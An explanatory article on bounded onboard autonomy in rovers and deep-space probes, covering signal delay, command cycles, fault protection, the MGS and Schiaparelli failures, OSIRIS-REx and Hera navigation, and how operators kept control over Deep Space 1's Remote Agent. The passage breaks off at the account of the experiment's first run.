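# Onboard Autonomy Under Ground Control in Planetary Rovers and Deep-Space Missions

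## Why distance forces space agencies to delegate

Onboard autonomy is the ability of a spacecraft to choose among actions using its own data, without first asking controllers on Earth. Space agencies build it into planetary rovers and deep-space probes because radio signals take minutes or hours to arrive and most missions can exchange data with Earth only at certain times. Mission operators keep ground authority, which means they set goals and limits, change the software, and can stop or override what runs on board. Bounded delegation means handing over a class of decisions to the spacecraft within these limits.

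In 1999, NASA tried an ambitious form of delegation in which an experiment called Remote Agent planned and ran activities aboard the Deep Space 1 probe. NASA engineers have since let the software on Mars rovers, including Curiosity (landed 2012) and Perseverance (landed 2021), make some choices about driving routes, scientific targets and the order of a day's work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied another arrangement, in which an operator and a group of robots could pass control of an assembly task back and forth. All of these designers had to account for how late and how rarely a person could intervene.

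### How long a signal takes

One-way light time, the time a radio signal takes to travel between Earth and a spacecraft, is the distance divided by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. For the Moon, 384,400 kilometres away, it is 1.3 seconds. Mars's distance from Earth varies between roughly 55 and 400 million kilometres, which *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (2026), a proposal for placing computers in Mars orbit, converts to delays of about 3 to 22 minutes. Saturn at its nearest is 1.2 billion kilometres away, a delay of 67 minutes, according to Visual Capitalist's *Animation*. NASA's *What Time is it in Space?*, written for people following the Cassini mission to Saturn, gives a range of 74 to 84 minutes.

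Many accounts give the signal delay to Mars as 4 to 24 minutes. NASA lists those figures beside distances of 35 million and 250 million miles, but light covers those distances in just over 3 and 22 minutes.

Controlling a spacecraft from Earth requires signals to travel both ways, because an operator has to see something before responding to it. When Curiosity landed on Mars, a signal took 13 minutes and 48 seconds to travel one way. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explained that operators of the orbiter Mars Express would learn of a fault on the spacecraft only after that delay, and that even an instant reply would take just as long to reach it.

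### Move and wait

Engineers first studied the problem at lunar range, where a radio signal's round trip takes about 2.6 seconds. That delay is enough to disrupt ordinary steering, since a vehicle moving at 5 miles an hour covers almost 6 metres before it ends. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, Adams (1961) had people follow a moving target through a transmission delay. In *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966) had thirty people steer along a course with a 2.6-second lag on their commands, to test an aid that predicted the vehicle's motion. A predictor works from commands already sent and cannot show a rock that no camera has photographed, so it helps much less on unknown ground.

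At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell asked people to grasp a small block through a simple remote manipulator, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. They reported in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963) that operators gave up continuous movement for a "move and wait" strategy, in which they made a short move, stopped, waited to see where the hand had ended up, and then made the next one. In later simulations for NASA, operators switched to this strategy at delays as short as a quarter of a second. Delay lengthened the task but did not make their alignment less accurate.

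The cost in time turned out to be regular. Sheridan and Ferrell could predict completion times under delay from measurements taken without it. Ferrell pursued the question in a doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964), and concluded from this line of work that the added time grows in proportion to the number of waits. Roughly,

$$T \approx T_0 + N(t_d + t_r)$$

where $T_0$ is the time the task takes without delay, $N$ is the number of times the operator stops to wait, $t_d$ is the round-trip delay and $t_r$ is the operator's reaction time. A ten-second task with five waits takes about 24 seconds at lunar range, if reactions take 0.2 seconds.

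Designers cannot shorten the light time in $t_d$, but they can reduce $N$. Supervisory control, which Ferrell and Sheridan set out in 1967, does this by having the operator start a short automatic routine at the remote site instead of moving the arm directly. The operator looks at the result and then starts the next routine, so one wait replaces a series of them. A second reason for putting some control at the remote site was that a slipping gripper needs a correction sooner than a distant operator could send one, even when the delay is small.

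*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) still recommends supervised autonomy over continuous joystick control at lunar distance. It favors a human operator for unfamiliar mechanical work wherever communication allows, with the machine handling only collision avoidance and force limits.

### Ten decisions on Mars

Suppose a drive needs ten successive decisions, each based on what the rover's cameras show after the previous step. If a person on Earth makes every decision, the signals' round trips add up to one hour when Mars is nearest and seven hours and 20 minutes when it is farthest, not counting the time spent driving and thinking. That is slow, but the drive could still conceivably be done within a day.

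Rover teams cannot control their vehicles continuously because they do not have a link that stays open. According to *The History of the Use of Orbiter Relay at Mars* (Gladden and Waggoner, 2025), the planet's rotation usually puts a lander out of sight of Earth for about 12 hours a day, and a fast direct link would need large, power-hungry equipment. Rovers therefore send most of their data to orbiters, which forward it to Earth. Curiosity typically gets three to five of these relay sessions in a sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes, according to *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016). New commands normally go up once per sol, in the Martian morning.

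Operators therefore work in command cycles, in which they receive data, plan on Earth, send commands and wait for the result. At one cycle per sol, the ten decisions take ten sols, a little over ten Earth days. The drive would take ten sols whether Mars were at its nearest or its farthest, because a sol is about 34 times as long as a signal's round trip even at the farthest distance.

If software on the rover makes the ten decisions, the team sends one set of commands and waits once, so the drive can fit into a single sol.

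For two months in 2024, Perseverance's self-driving software could not reliably find a way through unusually difficult ground, so people planned each drive only as far as they could safely see. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) reports that those 35 drives averaged 43 metres per sol, compared with 130 metres for the mission's 143 self-driven ones. The threefold gap overstates what self-driving adds, since the drives planned by people crossed harder terrain.

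### A rover's day

Navigators set an orbiter's path long in advance, so scientists can plan their observations months ahead. Lakdawalla explains in *Mars Operations*, however, that a rover team cannot plan a day until it has data on the rover's state and the surrounding terrain.

For Curiosity, the cycle starts with what the team calls the decisional pass, the last relay session whose data will reach Earth in time for the next planning shift. Engineers check the rover's health and how the previous plan went. Scientists pick targets and agree with the drive planners on a list of activities that fits the available time, energy and data volume. The team then turns the list into command sequences, which the rover will carry out in order or at set times. The team sends these to the rover after simulations, rule checks and a final approval meeting.

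When Curiosity landed, each ground planning cycle took 16 hours and two shifts of staff. Gaines and colleagues found that experience and better tools had cut this to nine and a half hours. *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) gives five hours as the goal for Perseverance. Even five hours is several times the longest round-trip signal time between Earth and Mars, so much of the delay in operating a Mars rover is human working time.

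Once a rover has its commands, it carries them out with nobody on Earth watching. One master sequence wakes the computer, starts each block of activity, cuts off any block that overruns and shuts the computer down to save energy. On sol 780, Curiosity's command window closed at 10 a.m. local time. The plan then called for housekeeping, measurements of nearby rocks, a drive, pictures of the new surroundings and a relay session to send them to Earth. Because nobody could intervene if a block ran long, the planners had added spare time to each one. When a block finished early, the rover waited out the remaining time.

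*Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) points out that images of a rover's new location reach Earth only shortly before the next day's planning. Unless onboard software picks the targets, the rover can spend the hours after a drive only on work that doesn't need precise aiming, such as wide panoramas or pictures of the sky.

The difference in length between Martian and Earth days adds to the delay. *Calculation of Operations Efficiency Factors for Mars Surface Missions* (2014) notes that a communication window at a fixed Martian hour comes about 40 minutes later on Earth each day. The data needed for the next plan therefore sometimes arrive so late in Earth's working day that the team must work through the night or miss the rover's next morning window. Curiosity's planners call the affected sols restricted sols. They send the new plan a day later, and until then they must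 keep the rover from driving away from the place the data describe. On that schedule, the ten decisions would take nearly twenty sols.

Gaines and colleagues measured lost productivity in three of Curiosity's science campaigns, which lasted 67 sols in total. On 32 of those sols, or 48 per cent, the rover made little progress towards the campaign's objectives. Twelve of the 32 followed a drive whose data had not yet reached the team. Another 13 were used for unexpected extra drives, and the remaining seven were either used for postponed work or left unfilled because planners lacked time. The rover had enough energy and waking time for an estimated 204 more hours of activity, so neither was the constraint. The study left out campaigns built around drilling, so the proportions may not hold for the mission as a whole.

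*The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) cites the same 48 per cent but is cautious about treating more onboard software as a simple remedy. It argues that software cannot yet reproduce much of what human operators do, such as judging how uncertain the ground ahead is and changing the route to suit. It considers this a larger obstacle to rover autonomy than weak onboard computers or limited radio links, which people often blame.

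### Autonomy and authority

A rover that drives forward five metres on a stored command is automated, because people fixed the action in advance. It has autonomy over how to get round a rock if its software chooses the path from new images. The people who chose the destination, marked the areas to avoid and can switch the software off still have authority over it.

ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) makes the same distinctions in engineering terms. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common rules for the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry. The standard defines onboard autonomy as the capability to manage routine or contingency operations without ground intervention for a given period. For deep-space missions, this period is typically ten days plus the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and the spacecraft and disrupts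 the radio link. The standard sets out four levels of autonomy for routine operations. The examples here apply its descriptions to earlier missions.

| Level | What happens on board | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Ground controls operations in real time; onboard capability covers only safety | Surveyor, NASA's lunar lander of the 1960s, working under direct command from Earth |
| E2 | Spacecraft stores commands prepared on the ground and releases them on schedule | Cassini at Saturn, running long command sequences between contacts |
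| E3 | Spacecraft adapts to events, using procedures prepared beforehand | Cassini's software for entering Saturn orbit, built to switch engines and resume the burn after a shutdown |
| E4 | Spacecraft replans its activities to reach goals | Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 |

Cassini appears twice because a level describes a function, and one spacecraft has many functions. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues write in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that Cassini's designers planned for only eight hours of contact with Earth once a week outside busy periods. Stored sequences were good enough for most of that time. But the spacecraft could not wait for a reply from Earth if its engine failed during orbit insertion, so the engineers built in a special response for that one manoeuvre.

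Ground operators keep their authority at higher levels of autonomy. ECSS requires that they be able to enable and disable every autonomous function individually. In normal operation, a function they have switched off must stay off until they switch it on again. The spacecraft must report every significant action its software takes, and failures the software cannot handle go to the ground, the highest level of failure handling. Pell and colleagues similarly designed Remote Agent so that operators could give it goals, individually timed commands, or both at once. *Space AI* (2025) describes the onboard selection of scientific targets in today's missions as decisions made "within pre-authorised bounds".

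A command from Earth can reach a rover too late to prevent trouble. If Mars is at its farthest, the link stays open throughout a drive, and an engineer orders a stop the instant an image shows trouble, the order still arrives 44 minutes after the rover took the picture. Verma and colleagues give Perseverance's average self-driving rate as about 92 metres an hour, so the rover would have gone another 67 metres by then. Engineers must therefore load any limit meant to prevent the trouble before the drive begins. For dangers that nobody foresaw, they rely on fault protection, onboard software that detects a dangerous condition and responds without waiting for Earth. If the software cannot fix the problem, it puts the spacecraft into safe mode, in which the spacecraft stops planned work and secures power, temperature and communication until instructions arrive.

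## Choosing which decisions to hand over

Before delegating a decision to the spacecraft, a mission team can ask four questions. Can the decision wait until people on Earth have seen the data? What would the mission lose by waiting? Will the people or the spacecraft have better information when the decision is due? How serious would a mistake be, and could anyone undo it?

The wear on Curiosity's wheels builds up over months, so engineers have time to study it, while an electrical fault may leave them only seconds to respond. People on Earth usually know more about the mission as a whole and can call in specialists or run simulations, but the spacecraft has newer measurements, which matter most when its surroundings or its own condition are changing quickly. Mistakes also vary in how easily they can be corrected. A rover can retake a badly aimed photograph on the next sol, but Spirit never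 got out of the soft sand it drove into in 2009.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Let $W$ be the cost of waiting for people to decide and $C$ the cost of a mistake. Let $p_s$ be the probability that the software chooses wrongly and $p_g$ the probability that people on the ground do. Delegating is cheaper on average if

$$p_s C < W + p_g C$$

If the decision cannot wait, $W$ includes everything the spacecraft could lose by doing nothing. Better information lowers $p_s$ or $p_g$. $C$ is higher when nobody can undo the mistake.

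Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a rover has just reached a new place and has an hour left for its laser instrument, which fires at a rock to find out what it is made of. If the rover waits for people to pick the rock, it loses the hour. If its software picks an uninteresting rock, it loses the hour plus energy and data volume that the team values at another half hour.

Now suppose the same rover could fill one of its few sample tubes, which it cannot reopen after sealing. If it waits for people to decide, it loses a whole sol's work, or eight hours. The team would give up 20 such sols, or 160 hours, to get back a wasted tube. In both cases the software chooses wrongly one time in five and people one time in twenty.

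| | Laser target | Sample tube |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Cost of a mistake | 1.5 hours | 160 hours |
| Average cost if the software decides | 0.3 hours | 32 hours |
| Average cost if people decide later | about 1.1 hours | 16 hours |
| Software error rate at which the two costs are equal | about 72% | 10% |

The team should let the software aim the laser but keep control of filling the tubes, although the software is equally reliable at both tasks. Waiting does eight times as much harm with a tube as with the laser, but a mistake does more than a hundred times as much. The software's error rate would have to fall by half before the team had any reason to let it fill tubes.

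Teams rarely know these error rates before the software has flown. Averages are also a poor guide to a loss that can happen only once, because a mission with a single spacecraft has no later attempts to offset it. A team may therefore limit the chance of irreversible harm, whatever the average loss. It can also split the decision, for example by letting the rover photograph candidate rocks on its own while people choose which one to sample.

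### Fault protection, step by step

Spacecraft have fault protection for problems that cannot wait for engineers on Earth. If a battery begins to overheat ten hours before the next contact, for example, engineers would diagnose the cause better than simple software could, but they would learn of it too late.

It begins with a monitor, a small program that reads a measurement at regular intervals, in this case the battery's temperature. Engineers set a threshold, say 35 °C, above which a reading counts as a sign of trouble. Because a single high reading may come from electrical noise, they add a persistence check, which trips the monitor only after several high readings in a row.

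If a monitor takes one reading a second and one reading in a thousand is false, it will raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes without a persistence check. Requiring five high readings in a row cuts this to about once in 30 million years, but delays real alarms by a few seconds. The second figure holds only if false readings are independent, which they often are not. A broken sensor can give the same wrong value indefinitely, so engineers also have the software compare separate sensors.

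Once a monitor trips, the software runs a response that engineers prepared for that symptom, whereas Remote Agent worked out the likely fault from a model of the spacecraft's parts. Responses usually start small. The software might turn off a heater and, if the temperature stays high, switch to a backup unit. If these measures fail, or if the fault threatens the whole spacecraft, the software enters safe mode. It abandons the stored command sequence, turns off nonessential equipment, and points the solar panels towards the Sun and an antenna towards Earth.

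Safe mode involves very little delegation, because the software decides only to stop and people decide what happens next. Engineers can tolerate some false alarms because an unnecessary stop wastes one or more command cycles, while a missed fault can lead to the loss of the spacecraft.

Safe mode does not help if the spacecraft can no longer receive commands, so engineers add a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, typically after several days, the software responds as if the receiving equipment has failed and tries alternatives in turn, such as a backup receiver or a different antenna, until a command gets through. The timer would also run out if the equipment worked but nobody sent a command, so operators set it to run longer than any planned gap in contact.

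### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Safe mode works because most spacecraft are in no danger while they do nothing. A parked rover or a probe coasting between planets can wait, but a probe arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at a set time and for long enough to enter orbit. If the engine stops early, the probe may fly past, usually without enough fuel for a second try.

A false alarm does little harm on an ordinary day, but during orbit insertion it could end the mission by interrupting the engine burn. Engineers therefore suspend the responses that would interrupt the burn and keep those that help to finish it, such as Cassini's routine for an engine failure. Software that would normally shut down an overheating engine may let it run during orbit insertion, because a damaged engine would harm the mission less than missing the planet.

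Suspending fault responses also means that the software will ignore some real faults, so engineers do it only during the critical period. The problem is worse during landing, because a lander under its parachute has no safe state in which to wait.

### Sampling the asteroid Bennu

Collecting a sample from an asteroid involves some choices that can wait for months and one that must be made in seconds. In October 2020, NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft descended to Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres across, touched it with a collecting head on the end of an arm, and backed away. *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025), written by the mission's project manager and lead scientist, describes how the team arrived at its plan.

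Before launch, scientists inferred from how quickly Bennu's surface warms and cools that it had large, beach-like areas of fine material, so engineers designed the spacecraft to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point. When it arrived in 2018, its cameras showed boulders almost everywhere, and the largest hazard-free areas were only 4 metres in radius. The boulders also made the laser altimeter's readings too erratic to guide the descent. The team switched to Natural Feature Tracking, in which the spacecraft estimates its position and velocity by matching its camera images to a catalogue of mapped surface features.

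People chose the site, narrowing fifty candidates to four by July 2019 and then to two, Nightingale and Osprey. Nightingale had more fine material, but an attempt at Osprey was about a tenth as likely to end in an abort. Most of the mission's planning board preferred Nightingale because a touchdown there was more likely to collect enough material. A minority thought that any attempt that reached the surface would probably collect enough, and that the estimates of fine material rested on assumptions nobody could confirm. Burns and Lauretta chose Nightingale, and the head of NASA's science directorate agreed.

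The team also drew a hazard map of the site. Its analysis showed that the spacecraft might tip by as much as 25 degrees on contact and then hit a boulder while backing away. The map marked every spot where the chance of damage exceeded a threshold, which was 0.5 per cent for the two final sites. By the earlier calculation, that threshold suits a team that considers damage about 200 times as bad as an abort.

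During the descent, the software repeatedly estimated where the spacecraft would touch down. If the predicted point lay in a marked area when the spacecraft was 5 metres up, the spacecraft would fire its thrusters and leave. The team estimated that the chance of this at Nightingale was below eight per cent. The software could only abort the touchdown, not choose another site or relax the threshold. A needless abort would have delayed the mission and required another attempt.

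According to *Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection*, the spacecraft came within 1 metre of its target and collected a sample on the first attempt. It brought back 121.6 grams, about twice the required 60. The result is strong evidence for the navigation but weaker evidence for the abort rule, which the spacecraft did not need.

A hazard map protects a spacecraft only if the software locates the spacecraft accurately. If the safe area is 4 metres in radius, a position error of a few metres could send the spacecraft onto a boulder even though the map showed clear ground at its estimated position. A state estimate is an estimate of a spacecraft's position, motion, orientation or condition. In two other missions, the software acted on a wrong state estimate.

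### Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost contact with its Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in November 2006, after ten years of operation. According to an internal review board's preliminary report, NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the trouble started with a harmless mismatch in the orbiter's memory.

The orbiter had two redundant control systems that should have had identical settings. In September 2005, operators updated the direction in which the main antenna would point in contingency mode, the orbiter's protective state after a fault. They entered the value with slightly different precision in the two systems. The difference had no practical effect, but the operators found it in a later memory readout and tried to correct it. In June 2006, they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses, which disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn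 and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode.

Neither error caused visible trouble for five months. Then, on 2 November, the operators commanded the panels to turn away from the Sun to control their temperature, and one panel hit its mechanical stop. The fault protection software diagnosed a stuck drive, switched to the backup controller and put the orbiter into contingency mode, which turned it so that sunlight fell directly on one of its two batteries. The battery overheated.

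The power software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging and cut charging short on every orbit. The second battery could not supply the whole spacecraft alone, and both batteries were probably flat within 12 hours. Throughout, the corrupted setting kept the antenna pointed away from Earth.

Controllers had one chance to see the problem, during a routine 13-minute contact at the start. They saw many alarms, but the data showed the panel drive turning freely on the backup hardware and gave no sign of immediate danger. At the next scheduled contact, about two hours later, the main receivers detected no normal signal. A command-loss timer set for several days would have expired long after the batteries were drained.

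By the four questions, the protective response to a stuck panel should still be delegated to the software, because the next contact might come too late. But the software twice inferred the wrong cause from a symptom, treating a panel at its stop as a jammed drive and a battery heated by the Sun as an overcharged one. NASA found that the fault protection could not handle the faults the orbiter probably encountered and that telemetry gave controllers too little information about the first one. Designers can therefore require that a protective response leave the spacecraft with power and a working radio link even if the diagnosis is wrong.

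The board also found that the operators had followed their procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the error. It said the mission should have reviewed the orbiter's control settings periodically. It found no direct evidence that staff and budget cuts had caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk. Settings that matter only in an emergency need particular care, because normal operation may never show that they are wrong.

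### Schiaparelli

ESA built the Schiaparelli lander to practise landing on Mars. On 19 October 2016, it began a descent that should have taken about six minutes. A signal takes at least that long to travel from Mars to Earth and back, so software had to make every decision. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the inquiry board's findings on what went wrong.

The lander tracked its orientation by measuring how fast it was turning and adding up the measurements. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its sensor could measure, and the sensor set a flag to show that it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, though it was swinging back and forth. The estimated orientation was therefore wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down. The project team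 had believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had tested this after the sensor was delivered.

The swinging soon died down, and the lander's radar began to measure the distance to the ground correctly. To turn this distance into an altitude, the software used the estimated orientation. In simplified form,

$$h = r\cos\theta$$

where $h$ is the altitude, $r$ is the distance along the radar beam and $\theta$ is the beam's angle from straight down. The beam was really pointing almost straight down, so $h$ should have been nearly equal to $r$. But the cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, which turns a distance of 3.7 kilometres into an altitude of minus 3.6 kilometres.

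The software compared the radar measurements with its other estimates and detected a conflict that lasted more than five seconds. The designers had prepared for a faulty radar but had not considered that the orientation estimate might be wrong. They also reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, so they programmed the software to use the radar data after a time limit even if the conflict remained. The software continued to combine accurate radar distances with the wrong orientation.

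The software released the parachute because the calculated altitude was below zero. It then started the braking thrusters but shut them off after three seconds. Its shutdown test combined height with speed, and the huge negative height outweighed the speed. The burn should have lasted 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at an estimated 540 kilometres an hour.

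Simple plausibility checks could have exposed the error. A lander cannot be below the ground while it is still descending, and it cannot drop 3.7 kilometres in one second. If its radar receives echoes from the surface, it cannot be hanging upside down. Tolker-Nielsen reports the board's view that the lander might still have landed safely, because the radar could have supplied a new estimate of its tilt. The software would have needed a rule for detecting the conflict and a backup method of landing with imperfect data.

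The software had largely followed its specification, so the deeper failure was that the engineers had too narrow a view of what could happen. Their simulations left out the rapid changes in a parachute's open area at supersonic speed, which could by themselves explain the violent swinging. The engineers also did not treat an overloaded sensor as a hazard. The board thought that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, and that the other weaknesses would then probably have gone unnoticed. A successful landing would therefore have been poor evidence that the software could cope with a bad state estimate.

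### Hera at Didymos

OSIRIS-REx navigated autonomously for a single descent, but ESA's Hera spacecraft is to do so over months of work around two asteroids. ESA's *Hera spacecraft in ‘rectangular orbit’ around target asteroids* reports that Hera has arrived and begun its first survey from 25 to 30 kilometres away. It is studying Didymos, 730 metres across, and its small moon Dimorphos, which a NASA probe struck in 2022 to test whether an impact could deflect an asteroid. In late November 2026, the pair was 193.5 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal took nearly 11 minutes each way.

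Hera's software combines camera images with readings from a laser altimeter and motion sensors. It can keep either asteroid in view if the spacecraft strays from its expected path, and it can steer the spacecraft away if it detects a risk of collision. ESA's *Cruise control* (2026) explains that the agency launched Hera in October 2024 without complete fault protection because missing the launch date would have made the journey much longer. The team had to watch the spacecraft closely until engineers supplied the missing software. Testing the functions for the asteroid phase took more than a year and a half and included 50 days of trials on the ground. Controllers uploaded the finished software in July 2026.

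ESA had planned to switch on Hera's fully autonomous mode only towards the end of the mission. According to GMV, which led development of the navigation system, ESA has used the mode since the start of operations at the asteroids. ESA gained confidence from two tests during the journey, in which the software tracked Earth shortly after launch and Mars during a flyby in 2025. This is the developer's own account, and it includes no figures for how accurately Hera has navigated at Didymos.

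"Fully autonomous" operation also leaves much work for people. ESA's *Finding Hera's way* (2026) describes a flight dynamics team of about ten people per shift that estimates Hera's orbit and the motion of both asteroids from radio signals and images. Several groups check the incoming data independently. The team then prepares detailed commands for the onboard guidance system, and this preparation can take ten hours at a time. Hera is due to release two small satellites early in 2027, and the team will also have to estimate their orbits.

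## Giving a spacecraft goals instead of timed commands: the Remote Agent

Hera's guidance software still depends on detailed commands that people prepare on Earth. Remote Agent, which ran Deep Space 1 in May 1999, took goals instead and worked out the commands on board. Its developers came from NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). NASA had launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine, which pushes very gently but can run for weeks. According to JPL, the probe was nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth when the experiment began, so a signal took almost seven minutes each way.

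In a traditional command sequence, a probe might turn at 10:00, take a picture at 10:20 and turn back at 10:30. If the turn takes longer than expected, the camera photographs the wrong patch of sky. Operators could instead give Remote Agent goals, such as photographing certain asteroids during the next week and running the engine 90 per cent of the time. The software would then choose the steps and their timing, including when to turn, switch on the camera and stop the engine.

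NASA's researchers wanted to reduce the work of operating a spacecraft. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, note that large planetary missions employed ground crews of 100 to 300 people. The small crew of Sojourner, the rover that landed on Mars in 1997, grew so tired in two months that they made command errors and lost chances to collect data. The researchers also argued that engineers could not write a response in advance for every combination of failures on a long mission, so they wanted the spacecraft to work out a response from a description of its parts.

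### Four programs and their models

Remote Agent consisted of four programs. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the developers' report on the project, describes what each one did.

| Program | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mission manager | Goals from Earth, covering a long period | The goals for the next few days |
| Planner | Those goals, the spacecraft's expected condition, and advice from the navigation and pointing software | A plan of tasks with flexible start and end times |
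| Executive | The plan, direct commands from Earth, and reports on the state of the equipment | Individual commands to the flight software, and requests for repairs or a new plan |
| Livingstone | Copies of the executive's commands, and simplified sensor readings | The likely state of each part, and suggested repairs |

The planner, the executive and Livingstone relied on models, which are general descriptions of how the spacecraft's parts behave and affect one another. The planner's model, for instance, ruled out taking pictures while the engine was thrusting. Engineers kept the models separate from the programs that reasoned with them, hoping that a later mission could reuse the programs and need only new models.

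### From a goal to a picture

One of the experiment's goals was to spend an hour a day on orbit determination, which means working out the probe's path through space. Deep Space 1 did this by photographing asteroids whose positions astronomers already knew.

The mission manager stored this goal in a list called the mission profile. Markers in the profile divided the mission into planning periods, and when a new period approached, the mission manager passed the relevant goals to the planner.

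The planner began with a plan containing little more than the goals and the probe's starting condition, and added tasks until the plan met every requirement in its model. Determining the probe's orbit required pictures of asteroids, so the planner got a list of suitable ones from the navigation software. The camera had to be on and pointing at the asteroid for each picture, so the planner added a turn and got its likely duration from the pointing software. Thrusting required 2,416 watts and a steady direction, so the planner scheduled it around the turns and pictures. When a choice led to a conflict, the planner went back and tried another. If it could not schedule pictures of every asteroid, it dropped the asteroids with the lowest priority.

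The finished plan went to the executive, which broke each task into commands. For "take navigation images", it told the camera to take a series of pictures and checked throughout that the camera stayed on. If the camera had gone off, the executive would have tried to turn it back on, because the plan required it to stay on during the task. Each task had a range of permitted start and end times, so a short repair would delay later tasks without ruining the plan.

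Livingstone used its model to predict what the sensors should show after each command. If the actual readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of faults that would explain them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power switch sticks one time in 1,000. One sensor measures the switch's position and another measures the current, and each is wrong one time in 100. The executive commands the switch off.

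- If both sensors still indicate "on", a stuck switch (one in 1,000) is a likelier explanation than two wrong sensors (one in 10,000).
- If only the position sensor indicates "on", that sensor is probably wrong (one in 100). A stuck switch would require the current sensor to be wrong as well (one in 100,000).

The model was deliberately coarse. It recorded that a switch could be stuck but not whether the cause was a failed driver or a contact welded by too much current, because the repair would be the same. Each component also had an "unknown failure" state, so Livingstone could identify a part as broken even if its behaviour matched no fault the engineers had described.

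Repairs, like plans, had to account for side effects. On Deep Space 1, one electronics board controlled both the mechanism that aimed the engine and the mechanism that turned the solar panels. Restarting the board might fix the engine's aim, but it would interrupt control of the panels. Livingstone therefore searched for the least demanding repair that preserved the other conditions the plan needed.

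### A camera that would not switch off

To test what happened when a repair failed, the engineers supplied false readings that made the camera's power switch appear stuck on. The plan was to turn the camera off after it had taken a series of pictures. Livingstone inferred from the readings that the switch was still on and recommended trying again. After repeated attempts, it classified the switch as permanently stuck.

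The executive could no longer carry out the plan, so it discarded the rest of it and put the spacecraft into a standby state. It then sent the planner a description of the spacecraft's condition, including the stuck switch. The planner produced a new plan that left the camera on and allowed for the camera's power use. Remote Agent then continued without the help from Earth that a spacecraft in safe mode would have needed.

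Replanning was slow. Bernard and colleagues report that the probe's processor took 50 to 90 minutes to generate a plan, while a signal could travel to Earth and back in under 14 minutes. Onboard planning could still save time, because signal travel is only a small part of a command cycle. But the planner was too slow for emergencies lasting seconds, so the executive, Livingstone and the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection had to handle those.

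In March 1999, the mission team decided to leave the camera on because they were worried about the thermal effects of switching it off. The experimenters therefore kept the simulated fault's false readings in place throughout the main two-day run, so Remote Agent never turned the camera off.

### How people kept control

People on Earth supplied the goals and could edit them during the mission. They also chose how much to leave to the software by sending a complete plan for the executive to carry out, a partial plan for the planner to finish, or goals alone. The experimenters intended to begin with complete plans and move on to goals once the mission team had gained confidence.

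The team also restricted what Remote Agent could do. Its models covered only some of the equipment, including the engine, the camera and parts of the pointing and power systems. It could turn the probe only in ways that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. The mission team limited thrusting to about 12 hours so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid flyby in July.

All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software passed through a small manager program, which had been on board since launch. The manager could start Remote Agent, end it normally or kill it if something went wrong. A single command from Earth or from the probe's fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues write in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this helped convince the mission team that they could easily take back control of the spacecraft.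 Remote Agent could still do harm before it was disabled, by issuing a bad command or by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity.

Fault protection remained active throughout. The engineers set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly earlier than fault protection did, so that it could try to fix them first. If Remote Agent took too long, fault protection would shut it down and handle the problem. This let the team test new fault-handling software while keeping the older software they trusted.

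An off switch is a crude control, however, because operators often want to correct one thing while the rest of the work continues. Pell and colleagues, who designed the larger system from which the experiment took a subset, found that such corrections were harder with an agent than with a fixed sequence. Because the plan's timing was flexible, operators could not know exactly what the spacecraft would be doing when their command arrived. For example, if they lowered the spacecraft's turning speed halfway through a plan, turns could run past their permitted end times and the plan would fail.

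Pell and colleagues considered four ways around this problem. Operators could put the spacecraft into standby before changing anything, which was predictable but interrupted useful work. They could tell the software to apply a change only under certain conditions, but a fault might prevent those conditions from arising. They could send information for the planner to use next time, or change only details that did not affect the plan. The last two options were safer but gave operators less control.

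The design also let operators overrule a diagnosis by telling Livingstone that a device it had classed as failed was working again. They could forbid the use of a working device, perhaps to save a degraded data recorder for an important observation. If they wrongly reported that a broken device was working, Remote Agent would try to use it, fail and diagnose the fault again, which would waste time but do little damage.

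### The first run

The experimenters had planned a 12-hour rehearsal before the two-day main test. Remote Agent would have followed a plan made on Earth, without using the engine or doing any planning of its own. But on 6 May a fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and the recovery took about a week. The mission team then took back another week to prepare for the July flyby, leaving the experiment one of its three weeks. The two groups agreed to skip the rehearsal.

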